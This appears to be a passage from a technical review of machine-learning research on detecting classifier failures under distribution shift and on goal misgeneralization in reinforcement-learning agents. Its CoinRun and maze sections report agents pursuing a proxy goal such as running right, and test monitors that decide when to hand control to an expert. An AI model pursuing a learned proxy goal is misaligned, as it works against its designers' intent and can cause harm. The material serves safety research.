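Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a classifier $f$ as the set of inputs that it labels correctly,

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer. The ideal monitor accepts the inputs in this set and rejects all others, so its task is failure detection.

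Changed inputs show how predicting errors differs from detecting novelty. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images by factors of 2, 3 and 4, a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, respectively. None of these factors is an obvious boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images. A detector that flagged every image at factor 2 would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught.

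They also tested how much a perfect novelty detector would help. They paired each of three training sets with nine sets of shifted images, covering new classes, changed appearance and adversarial attacks (small alterations designed to fool a network). Because they knew which images were shifted, they could simulate a detector that rejected all of those and accepted all familiar ones. In most of the new-class tests, this detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all on familiar images. It missed a larger share in the other tests, where it also discarded many correct answers.

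The 7% depends on how common new classes are in the test. If ten of a thousand photographs show new objects and the classifier mislabels 6% of the rest, it makes about 69 errors, and a perfect new-class detector catches only ten of them.

*Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) makes the same argument about ImageNet classifiers. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labelled 36.2% of the restyled pictures in ImageNet-R, and a CLIP-trained version 60.6%. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary photographs, MSP accepted 71.6% of the restyled pictures for the first network and 92.3% for the second. The second result would score much worse on a benchmark that counts every restyled picture as novel. But at least 49% of the accepted answers from the first network were wrong, compared with at least 34% from the second.

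*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to a split between research fields. Separate groups worked on detecting misclassifications, abstaining, estimating uncertainty and detecting novel inputs. All said they wanted to prevent a classifier's silent failures, but each used its own tests and rarely compared its scores with the others'.

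The idea has since spread to aviation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on camera-based aircraft landing, adopts Guérin and colleagues' definition and treats novelty as a rough proxy for error at best. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), also on camera-based landing, proposes testing the network's internal representation. An input is in scope if that representation contains the meaningful features on which the network's prediction relies. This test could catch a confident but unsupported prediction on an ordinary-looking picture. However, someone must first check that the network relies on the right features. If a bird classifier relies on water, the test would accept the photograph of the boat because it contains water.

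### The case for detecting new classes

Jaeger and colleagues accept that an outlier label suits problems with no classification task, such as some kinds of anomaly detection. Even where there is a classifier, a user may want to find new classes. For example, a biologist with a wildlife camera may want pictures of species missing from the label list, so that she can collect examples and add a category. A failure detector would mix these with blurred pictures of deer that the classifier got wrong. The images it should flag would also change whenever she retrained the classifier, whereas a species counts as new until she adds it to the list.

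A classifier can also be right by luck. If fog hides a bird completely, a classifier with two possible answers may still be right half the time. Failure detection counts a flag on a lucky guess as a false alarm, although nothing in the picture supports the answer. With many test images, this affects all scores in much the same way, so it matters less for comparing detectors than for interpreting a flag on one image.

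These are good reasons to keep new-class benchmarks, but a high new-class AUROC still isn't evidence of safety. In the ImageNet-OOD experiments, for example, Max-Logit was slightly better than MSP at detecting new classes but worse at detecting failures.

### The risk–coverage curve

A classifier that may abstain can answer fewer questions in order to make fewer mistakes. Coverage is the share of inputs that it still answers, and risk is the error rate on those answers. For a confidence score $g$, a threshold $\tau$ and $N$ inputs,

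$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : g(x_i)\geq\tau\}}{N}, \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : g(x_i)\geq\tau \text{ and the answer is wrong}\}}{\#\{i : g(x_i)\geq\tau\}}.$$

Lowering the threshold step by step traces out the risk–coverage curve. The area under it, AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. As an example, we can rank five predictions from most to least confident.

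| Prediction added | Coverage | Errors so far | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 60% | 1 | 1/3 |
| Right | 80% | 1 | 1/4 |
| Wrong | 100% | 2 | 2/5 |

The five risks average about 0.20. If both errors had come last, the average would have been 0.13, the lowest possible with two errors in five predictions. AURC therefore depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the score. Jaeger and colleagues join the points with straight lines before measuring the area, which gives about 0.16 here, but the two methods nearly agree when there are thousands of predictions.

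AUROC doesn't have this property. In the example, a correct answer ranks above a wrong one in five of six pairs, so the AUROC for failure detection is 83%. If a better classifier gets the fifth prediction right and nothing else changes, the only remaining error is in the middle of the ranking. AUROC then falls to 50%, even though the average risk improves from 0.20 to 0.16.

Many confidence scores require changes to training, which alter the classifier's errors. ConfidNet, for example, trains an extra network to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Its developers reported that it detected errors on CIFAR-100 with a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the softmax over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result, but dropout had also made the classifier more accurate, and it had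 the lower (better) AURC, at 0.067 compared with 0.073 for ConfidNet.

### Which score won on each kind of shift

Jaeger and colleagues then built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, to compare the scores from all four fields. It has six main datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small pictures), SVHN (house numbers), iWildCam (wildlife photographs), Camelyon (tissue images) and BREEDS (ImageNet pictures sorted into 13 broad categories).

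The benchmark covers three kinds of shift, which are corruption, new subclasses and new classes. The team corrupted pictures with 15 types of damage, such as noise and blur, each at five strengths. New subclasses are unfamiliar varieties of known categories, such as an unseen kind of ape for a classifier that separates apes from bears. The team also counted tissue images from other hospitals as new subclasses, although a new hospital is closer to a change in appearance. For new classes, they used pictures from other datasets or held out 40% of a dataset's classes. In these new-class tests, they removed the classifier's errors on familiar pictures so that the results reflected only the new classes.

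The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for CIFAR-100. The first three columns are for a convolutional network (CNN), and the last two are for a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet. A ViT processes an image as a sequence of patches. For the test on new subclasses, the team trained separate classifiers on broader categories.

| Test pictures | CNN: MSP | CNN: MSP with dropout | CNN: Max-Logit | ViT: MSP | ViT: Mahalanobis |
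|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 70.2 | 67.0 | 87.6 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted | 289 | 269 | 312 | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New subclasses | 230 | 217 | 233 | 70.0 | 158 |
| New classes: CIFAR-10 | 312 | 311 | 318 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes: TinyImageNet | 321 | 318 | 270 | 255 | 222 |
| New classes: house numbers | 533 | 546 | 544 | 456 | 470 |

MSP, with or without dropout, was best or close to best on familiar, corrupted and new-subclass pictures across nearly all datasets. Max-Logit and Mahalanobis distance did better on many of the new classes, especially those from a very different dataset, though not on the house numbers in this table. Mahalanobis distance did particularly badly on new subclasses, where its AURC was more than twice MSP's.

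The rows do not measure how harmful each shift is, because every answer to a new class counts as an error and there are almost three times as many house numbers as CIFAR-100 test pictures. With the dataset sizes and accuracy that the team reports, even a perfect ranking would give the CNN an AURC of about 475 on the house numbers.

Rounding errors may partly explain why MSP looked weak in earlier work. When a classifier is very confident, a computer can round many different softmax values to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On CIFAR-10, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised the ViT's AUROC for failure detection from 85.9% to 94.9%. The effect was much smaller for the less confident CNN.

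The team also used dropout to test whether disagreement between runs specifically indicates novelty, as the theory behind ensembles suggests. The disagreement term showed no advantage over the ambiguity term on shifted data, which fits Li and colleagues' argument that such disagreement need not identify new classes.

Larger pictures gave similar results. Averly and Chao found that MSP was generally best at separating right from wrong answers on ImageNet photographs and on four sets with a changed look. No score was clearly best on eight sets of new classes. They also set the threshold to accept 95% of the familiar photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, instead of 95% of all familiar ones. Photographs it labelled wrongly tend to have low scores, so the new threshold was stricter, and every score accepted fewer new objects. MSP improved the most and caught up with the others.

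Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, tested image changes made by a real camera instead of software. They showed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them about 202,000 times, with the lights on or off and with different exposure and sensitivity settings. Of the five scores compared, ViM was the best at detecting new classes but one of the two worst at flagging errors on these photographs. As the classifier's accuracy approached zero, ViM's scores for the photographs indicated greater familiarity. MSP followed accuracy much more closely.

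The evidence on ReAct is less consistent. It was among the better scores in the camera experiment, and Guérin and colleagues found that its benefits were clearest when they judged monitors by how well they detected the classifier's errors. But on ImageNet-OOD it was among the worst at failure detection. One difference is that Guérin and colleagues used the test labels to choose the best threshold for each monitor, which an engineer could not do after deployment.

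Thresholds are a problem for MSP too. Jaeger and colleagues tested a method that uses familiar validation data to choose a threshold with a guaranteed maximum risk. Using ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 with a risk limit of 15%, they found that the guarantee held on familiar test pictures but began to fail as corruption increased.

### The 2025 extension to other features and training methods

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, used the FD-Shifts procedure to test whether the best score depends on the network's features and training. They compared a CNN trained from scratch with a pretrained ViT on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader categories, and the 200-class TinyImageNet. They measured how far each set of new images was from the training set in CLIP's feature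 space, then grouped the sets as near, middle or far.

They also varied the training. One method, Deep Gamblers, treats classification as a bet. The network divides its probability between the classes and an extra option to abstain, and training minimizes

$$-\log\big(o\,p_y(x) + p_{\text{abstain}}(x)\big),$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $o$ is the payoff. With a payoff of 3, betting is worthwhile only if some class has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Another method, from DeVries and Taylor, lets the network see part of the correct answer during training but charges it for asking. The network's willingness to do without the hint becomes its confidence score. The third, ConfidNet, leaves the classifier's ordinary training unchanged.

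Besides AURC, they used AUGRC, which Traub and colleagues proposed in 2024. AURC divides the errors among accepted inputs by the number of those inputs, so one very confident error has a large effect. If the most confident of five predictions is wrong and the rest are right, the risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 as more predictions are accepted, with an average of 0.46. AUGRC divides by all five inputs at every step, which gives 0.2 throughout. It measures the share of all inputs, including those on which the classifier abstains, for which a user would receive a wrong answer.

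The main results came from statistical tests on the scores' ranks, which identified groups of scores that were tied for best.

| Test pictures | CNN trained from scratch | Pretrained ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar pictures | MSP and other scores based on the softmax | MSP and other scores based on the softmax |
| Near new classes | Energy, Max-Logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA, ViM |
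| Middle and far new classes | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm and kernel PCA, with ViM on far classes |

NNGuide adjusts the energy score using similar training pictures. The fDBD score uses the input's distance to the boundaries between classes, and CTM compares the input's features with a typical direction for each class. GradNorm measures how strongly training towards equal class probabilities would change the network's last layer. Kernel PCA measures how poorly the main patterns in the training features reconstruct the input's features.

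Dropout helped when there were many classes and hurt when there were few. On familiar TinyImageNet pictures, the best AUGRC (multiplied by 1,000) was 91.4 with dropout and 97.1 without. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, it was 4.5 with dropout and 3.9 without. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, dropout gave better results on only half of the new-class sets. The paper recommends ConfidNet training when using dropout, and ConfidNet gave the best result in 24 of 36 tests. But ConfidNet uses an ordinary classifier, so these results are weak evidence that special training of the classifier helps.

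The study makes it harder to recommend one score for new classes, because the ranking changed with the network's features. It supports the earlier finding that MSP is good at detecting errors on familiar pictures. It doesn't change what FD-Shifts found for corruption and new subclasses, because all of the study's shifted sets contain new classes. The ranks also don't show how large the differences between scores are, and the ViT's pretraining may have included some of the supposedly new classes. For the ViT, the paper's abstract emphasizes GradNorm and kernel PCA under stronger shifts, while its conclusion says that softmax-based scores stayed competitive throughout.

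### When accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy after a shift

If a classifier makes fewer errors, a detector has fewer to catch. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also tend to have higher accuracy on many shifted datasets. If this always held, a developer could choose the model that is most accurate on familiar data without knowing which shift to expect.

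The camera experiment mostly fits the pattern. Baek and colleagues tested 11 models, which ranked in nearly the same order on the original pictures and the new photographs (rank correlation of about 0.93). How far the scores fell was harder to predict. EfficientNet-B0 and B3, two versions of one network, scored 88.1% and 88.3% on the originals, but averaged 58.1% and 66.2% over the manual camera settings.

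The relation can also differ between models with different training data. Averly and Chao report the accuracies below, in per cent. ImageNetV2 was collected about a decade after ImageNet by the same method, so it is the closest to the familiar data.

| Network | ImageNetV2 | Sketches | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 72.4 | 24.1 | 36.2 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.5 | 35.5 | 60.6 |
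| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 68.8 | 48.2 | 77.6 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | 75.8 | 59.6 | 87.7 |

The three CLIP models rank in the same order in every column. But the ordinary ResNet-50 beats two of them on ImageNetV2 and loses to both on sketches and restyled pictures. CLIP learned from a much more varied collection of images, so these styles were probably less new to it.

Averly and Chao also found that errors are usually easier to detect in more accurate classifiers. One exception was a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe, which was more accurate than many other models but made errors that were harder to detect. On shifted images, part of the trend comes from their measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that are accepted. Even a detector that accepts every answer gets a higher F1 on a more accurate classifier, scoring 0.53 when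 the classifier's accuracy is 36.2% and 0.75 when it is 60.6%.

In FD-Shifts, the type of shift was a poor guide to how much AURC worsened. The benchmark classes its wildlife, tissue and BREEDS shifts as new subclasses, but the AURC of a CNN using MSP (multiplied by 1,000, lower is better) rose from 62 to 70 on wildlife photographs, from 10 to 143 on tissue and from 8 to 175 on BREEDS. On tissue, results on familiar data did not predict results after the shift either. A ViT with dropout had a slightly better AURC than one without on familiar tissue (0.05 compared with 0.09), but a much worse one after the shift (304 compared with 62.5). AURC combines accuracy with how well confidence ranks errors, so accuracy alone may differ less.

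A broken spurious correlation can reverse the relation completely. Return to the coloured digits, and suppose that a classifier follows colour in a share $q$ of the images where shape and colour conflict, and shape in the rest. Its accuracies are then

$$A_{\text{train}} = 0.75 + 0.10\,q, \qquad A_{\text{test}} = 0.75 - 0.65\,q.$$

For each point of training accuracy that the classifier gains by using colour, it loses 6.5 points of test accuracy. Choosing the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data would select the one that relies most on colour.

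Tabular data may not follow the pattern for a related reason. A row about a person omits much that affects the outcome, so two people with identical rows may have different outcomes, and the proportion of such people with each outcome may vary from place to place. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Jiashuo Liu, Tianyu Wang and colleagues (2023) found that such changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ were common in tabular data and that findings from covariate shift might not hold there.

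*ODP-Bench* (2025) uses the same distinction to explain its results on photographs with new backgrounds. Accuracy on familiar data is therefore most useful for choosing between similarly trained models when the relation between input and label is stable. Checking that it is stable generally requires some labelled data from the new setting.

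## CoinRun: an agent pursues the wrong goal in a level that looks ordinary

The best-known example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a platform video game. The player starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles, avoids enemies and tries to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few routes.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 such levels. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy so that rewarded actions become more likely. The policy is the rule that turns each screen image into a probability for each action. The only reward here was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the episode. In every training level the coin stood at the far right, next to a wall. The team then moved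 the coin to a random reachable place. The trained agent still handled the obstacles and enemies well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

### What changed on the screen

In training, going right earned the same reward as going to the coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The test levels contain no new objects, but the coin can be elsewhere, so the two behaviors no longer earn the same reward. This is a broken spurious correlation, in which the right-hand end of the level is the spurious feature.

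The correlation in training was perfect, unlike the one with the coloured digits, so no training screen showed a coin in the middle of a level. Until a displaced coin comes into view, the screen shows nothing unusual. A detector that responds to the coin together with its surroundings could flag the first screen where the coin appears, but one that responds to the objects separately, or to the general look of the screen, would not.

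Langosco and colleagues produced similar failures in other games. In one, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it kept running to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless.

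### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

An agent that falls into a pit and an agent that runs past the coin both score zero. Langosco and colleagues call the first a failure of capability generalization (a competence failure) and the second goal misgeneralization. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incapable agent only causes accidents.

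Their formal test compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that a policy takes:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The first, $p_{\text{agt}}$, is the probability of the path if an agent with some goal $R$ produced it, averaged over the possible goals with weights $\eta_{\text{agt}}$. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}$, is the probability of the path if a "device" produced it, where a device is a fixed rule $d$ that turns observations into actions without pursuing a goal. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is, on average, larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

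The team tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. Any accessible square could be the goal, and a device reacted only to the kind of square directly ahead of it. The table gives negative log probabilities, so lower numbers mean a better explanation.

| Path | As an agent | As a device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal's usual place, goal there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
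| Shortest route to the usual place, goal moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless they meet a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the moved goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row is goal misgeneralization. The gap of 15.9 means the path is about eight million times more probable if an agent produced it than if a device did. The third row is a competence failure. Fifty moves chosen at random from four directions have a negative log probability of 50 ln 4, or about 69, so neither explanation predicts the path better than chance. The test for goal-directedness doesn't distinguish the second row from the fourth, so the definition also requires low reward.

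This tests the definition more than it provides evidence about trained agents, since the team generated the paths from hand-written rules designed to imitate each failure. They also concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments and that it is hard to write a sensible list of possible goals. For CoinRun they used a simpler method, counting agents that died or got stuck as capability failures and agents that reached the end of the level without the coin as cases of goal misgeneralization.

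### Moving some of the coins during training

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin displaced in different shares of the levels. Displacing it in only 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. The original levels already varied widely in layout and enemies, but this didn't help because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

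A little variation is not always enough. In the maze, the team placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. The displaced coins could be anywhere in a level, but cheese in a small region was still close to the corner, so a mouse that ran there would usually end up near it.

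*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines how the training objective affects this. Suppose that 1% of CoinRun levels have a displaced coin. An agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1 of the 10 points on average, and training that only approximately maximizes average reward may stop there. Regret is the difference between the best achievable reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. On a displaced-coin level it can be the full 10 points, however rare such levels are. Minimizing the largest regret,

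$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}\,\big[V^{*}(\theta)-V^{\pi}(\theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ is a level, $V^*$ the best achievable expected reward and $V^{\pi}$ the reward of policy $\pi$, therefore rules out an agent that ignores the coin. The idea resembles GroupDRO, with levels in place of groups of images. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can survive approximate maximization of average reward but not minimax expected regret. In grid-world experiments, methods based on regret were more robust than random variation of the levels, though they did not always find the policy that the theory calls for. The levels available to such a method must also include some that separate the true goal from the proxy, which means that somebody has to allow the coin to move.

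A language model can sometimes identify an ambiguous goal before the agent meets an unfamiliar maze. In Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, GPT-4 Turbo was given a description of the maze task and records of the agent's training runs, and was asked how the agent might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, it identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. The researchers then trained the agent further, using GPT-4's preferences between pairs of runs as a reward. Test reward improved for seven sizes of the cheese region and stayed level for three. It did not improve where the cheese was always in the corner, which was the case where the agent most needed correcting.

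### Which cue becomes the goal

The CoinRun agent might have learned to go right, or it might have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the agent's critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, had its highest estimate just before the wall, where the coin would have been. So the policy and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin.

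An agent's choice between visual cues is also hard to predict. The team trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, generalizing by colour instead of shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as red crosses and black rings, and found that these agents tended to generalize by shape instead. Crosses had the most influence on their choices and black had the least, so the two results may differ because of the particular objects used.

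Brown and Young also asked whether agents behave coherently when they face objects they never had to choose between. They placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from 24 objects, some with a colour or shape absent from training, and ran 100 episodes per pair. They then gave each object a score, so that

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}.$$

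If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, then under this formula it should choose A over C 88% of the time. An agent with erratic preferences would not fit this pattern. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Most of these agents therefore ranked objects consistently when faced with unfamiliar choices, even though their training had never required them to.

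Many of the agents trained on two goals in turn, and the first goal affected what they learned from the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, that feature gained value, and the second goal's new feature gained much less than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young relate this to gradient starvation, in which a feature that is already sufficient for the task suppresses the learning of others. The same process could explain why agents that learn to "go right" in CoinRun learn little about the coin.

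### An agent that may ask for help

An agent with the wrong goal would do less damage if it handed over control when it met something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained a weak agent on levels with the coin at the far right and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. The weak agent then played levels with randomly placed coins. At each time step, a rule determined whether the weak agent asked the expert to choose that step's action. Each experiment covered 1,000 level seeds, the numbers from which the program generates levels.

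The team compared rules under which the agent asked the expert equally often. If it asked on 20% of steps under each of two rules, the better rule was the one under which it reached more coins. This let the team avoid assigning a value to the expert's time, which would vary between applications.

Five of the rules measured the weak agent's confidence in its action. They used:

- the highest action probability, which is MSP applied to actions;
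- the highest logit;
- the probability of the action that the agent actually drew from its distribution;
- the logit of that action;
- the entropy of all the action probabilities.

The thresholds came from values recorded on the training levels. For example, the agent might ask for help whenever its highest probability was below the 20th percentile of those values.

With the threshold set at any percentile, the agent asked on almost exactly that percentage of steps in the displaced-coin levels too. The team reports this as a convenience for setting how often the agent asks, but it also means that the agent was about as confident overall in the new levels as in the old ones. If the match were exact at every percentile, the AUROC for telling steps in the two kinds of level apart would be 50%.

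The agent still did better with any of the five rules than with no help, even when it asked for help very rarely, and the rules did not differ significantly. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view.

An agent that has learned to run right can remain confident on a clear stretch of floor even when the coin has been moved elsewhere. Trinh and colleagues therefore tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that works on the observations themselves. It trains a network to map familiar inputs into the smallest possible sphere, then scores each new input by its distance from the centre. They gave one version the raw screen images and another the weak agent's features, taken from the next-to-last layer of its policy network. The version using features clearly beat the confidence rules, but the one using raw images barely did. The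 researchers suggest that a coin covers too few pixels for its position to stand out among the backgrounds, ground colours and monsters.

They then had the agent ask at random, with the same probability at every step. This significantly outperformed all five confidence rules and did about as well as the anomaly detectors.

The likely reason is timing. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps, the coin is at step 50, and the agent may ask for help on 20 steps. If it asks at random, about ten requests come before the coin, when the expert can still steer the agent to it. If it asks only at the wall, none do. The Deep SVDD version with features also spread its requests through the level, but the team found no correlation between them and the coin's appearance, so its advantage over the confidence rules doesn't show that it detected anything.

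Almost any help from a competent expert raises an agent's score, so outscoring an agent with no help doesn't show that a rule triggers requests at the right times. Comparing the rule with random asking at the same rate does test this, and none of these rules clearly did better than random asking.

### Two helpers trained on the test levels

To find out how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two helper policies on the displaced-coin levels. At each step, a helper chose between the weak agent's action and the expert's. One helper took the raw screen image as input, and the other took the weak agent's features. A developer would not normally have the test levels to train on, so the helpers show only what is possible. Both far outperformed every other rule, and even the expert playing alone.

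| What the helper sees | Asks with the coin present | Asks with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The weak agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first helper learned to ask when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The second tended to ask near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether and how far to jump. In many levels the coin was on a ledge, so the expert's help there often led to the coin. The team infers that the weak agent's features do not record the coin. A helper that can't tell where the coin is would need another sign of when help is useful, and ledges are a good one. This would also explain why confidence and the feature-based detector did not respond to the coin.

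### Whether the features really omit the coin

The comparison between the helpers is good evidence for the inference, because both worked with the same weak agent and expert but only one learned to ask when it saw the coin. A plausible cause is that the agent gains nothing from a feature that marks the coin once running right earns full reward, just as the classifier never had to tell cats from dogs. Langosco and colleagues had found something similar in their own CoinRun agent, whose policy and critic shared a convolutional network. Over 950 images from different stages of the levels, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate of future reward.

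The failures of the other rules provide little evidence that the coin is missing from the features. Deep SVDD failed to beat random asking with the features, but it also failed with the raw images, which contain the coin. The agent's steady confidence doesn't show that the coin is missing either, since an agent might register the coin and still be sure that it should run right.

Two observations by Langosco and colleagues suggest that the coin had some influence on their agents. First, they calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Even agents trained without any displaced coins missed the real coin less often than this baseline predicts. Second, maps of which pixels affected the critic's estimate occasionally highlighted the coin, though the end wall appeared more important. The two teams trained separate agents, so neither observation refutes the later paper's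 inference about its own agent. But they make the statement in its abstract that "the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all" seem too strong as a general claim about such agents.

The helper asked less than half as often when a coin was present (6.1% versus 13.4%), which is hard to square with the ledge explanation. If coins are often on ledges and the helper asks near ledges, we might expect it to ask more when a coin is present. It may have asked on the approach, before the coin came into view, but we can't tell from the reported averages. The difference could also mean that some information about the coin did reach the helper.

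The behaviour at the wall is similarly ambiguous. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent realizes there that there is no coin to find, which would require it to have a representation of the coin. A simpler explanation is that its confidence falls because the situation is new. Training episodes ended at the coin, so the agent had hardly ever stood at the wall with the game still running.

Even if the second helper made no use of the coin, there are at least three explanations besides a complete absence of the coin from the agent's network:

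1. The coin may be present in earlier layers and lost by the next-to-last one, which keeps what the agent needs in order to choose an action.
2. The features may contain the coin in a form that is hard to extract. The helper learned from reward alone, and asking near ledges already earned a great deal of it, so its training gave it little reason to look further. It may have settled for a shortcut, as the weak agent did.
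3. The network may have learned one feature for "coin beside the end wall", since the two always appeared together. A coin in the middle of a level might not activate that feature.

Trinh and colleagues report no direct test of whether the agent's features reflect the coin. One could paint the coin out of screens where it is displaced and compare the agent's features for the two versions. Because the ledges would be the same in both, any difference would come from the coin. If the features differed, a classifier could be trained to tell the versions apart on some levels and tested on others, which would show whether the difference is consistent enough to use. Repeating this for each layer would separate the first explanation from the others, and including coins beside the wall would test the third.

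The distinction matters less for a monitor that reads only the last features, because it can't use information it can't extract. But it does affect the remedy. If an earlier layer represents the coin, reading that layer may be enough. If no layer does, the monitor has to use the raw image or the agent has to be retrained.

### Later tests of when to hand over control

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, extends the experiment to 19 environments, which are grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot tasks. A "novice" that has mastered its training tasks meets changed ones, and a rule decides at each step whether the novice or an expert acts. This time, each request for help subtracts $\alpha \bar{R}$ from the reward, where $\bar{R}$ is roughly the expert's average reward per step and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. At $\alpha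 = 1$, leaving everything to the expert earns about zero.

Setting a threshold is difficult here because the expert is unavailable before deployment. The team simulated this situation by training a deliberately weakened novice and using the real novice as its expert, then chose the threshold that worked best for this pair on the training tasks. Replacing the simulation with a check under the true test conditions improved results little in most environments, so poorly chosen thresholds were rarely the main problem.

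Asking at random again did surprisingly well, beating more sophisticated rules in several environments. No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Among rules trained on the test tasks, those that received the raw observation again did better than those that received only the novice's features or action probabilities, this time in 15 of the 19 environments. The gap was smaller in the grid puzzles, where the novice's features already capture most of what matters.

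Danesh and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion than the 2024 paper. They suggest that a novice trained only to work alone does not acquire helpful, easily extractable information about its own uncertainty. This is compatible with the second explanation above, but also with the novice having no such information at all. Their benchmark doesn't retest the coin either. It includes CoinRun, but moves the novice from easy levels to hard ones without deliberately changing where the coin is, so failures there are more likely to come from a lack of competence than from pursuing the wrong goal.

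That difference may explain why the ranking of the methods reversed. Deep SVDD on the agent's features had beaten the confidence rules when coins were displaced, but in the new benchmark, rules based on the logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. A harder jump can make an agent unsure what to do, while a coin in the wrong place may not. The comparison needs checking, though, because the paper describes the Deep SVDD rule in two incompatible ways. The main text says the agent hands control to the expert when an observation is far from the familiar ones, but the appendix says it does so when the anomaly score is below the threshold, which would mean asking for help with the most familiar observations.

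If confidence thresholds trigger requests for help at the wrong times, a developer can instead train a detector on labelled examples of when help was needed. *INSIGHT* (2025) did this for robot policies that take images and language as input. On familiar data, the trained detector was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 48.4% for a threshold on entropy. Both caught about four-fifths of the cases where help was needed, but only 32% of the threshold's requests were justified, compared with 80% of the detector's. A developer who hasn't foreseen that the coin might be moved would not have labelled examples of that case.

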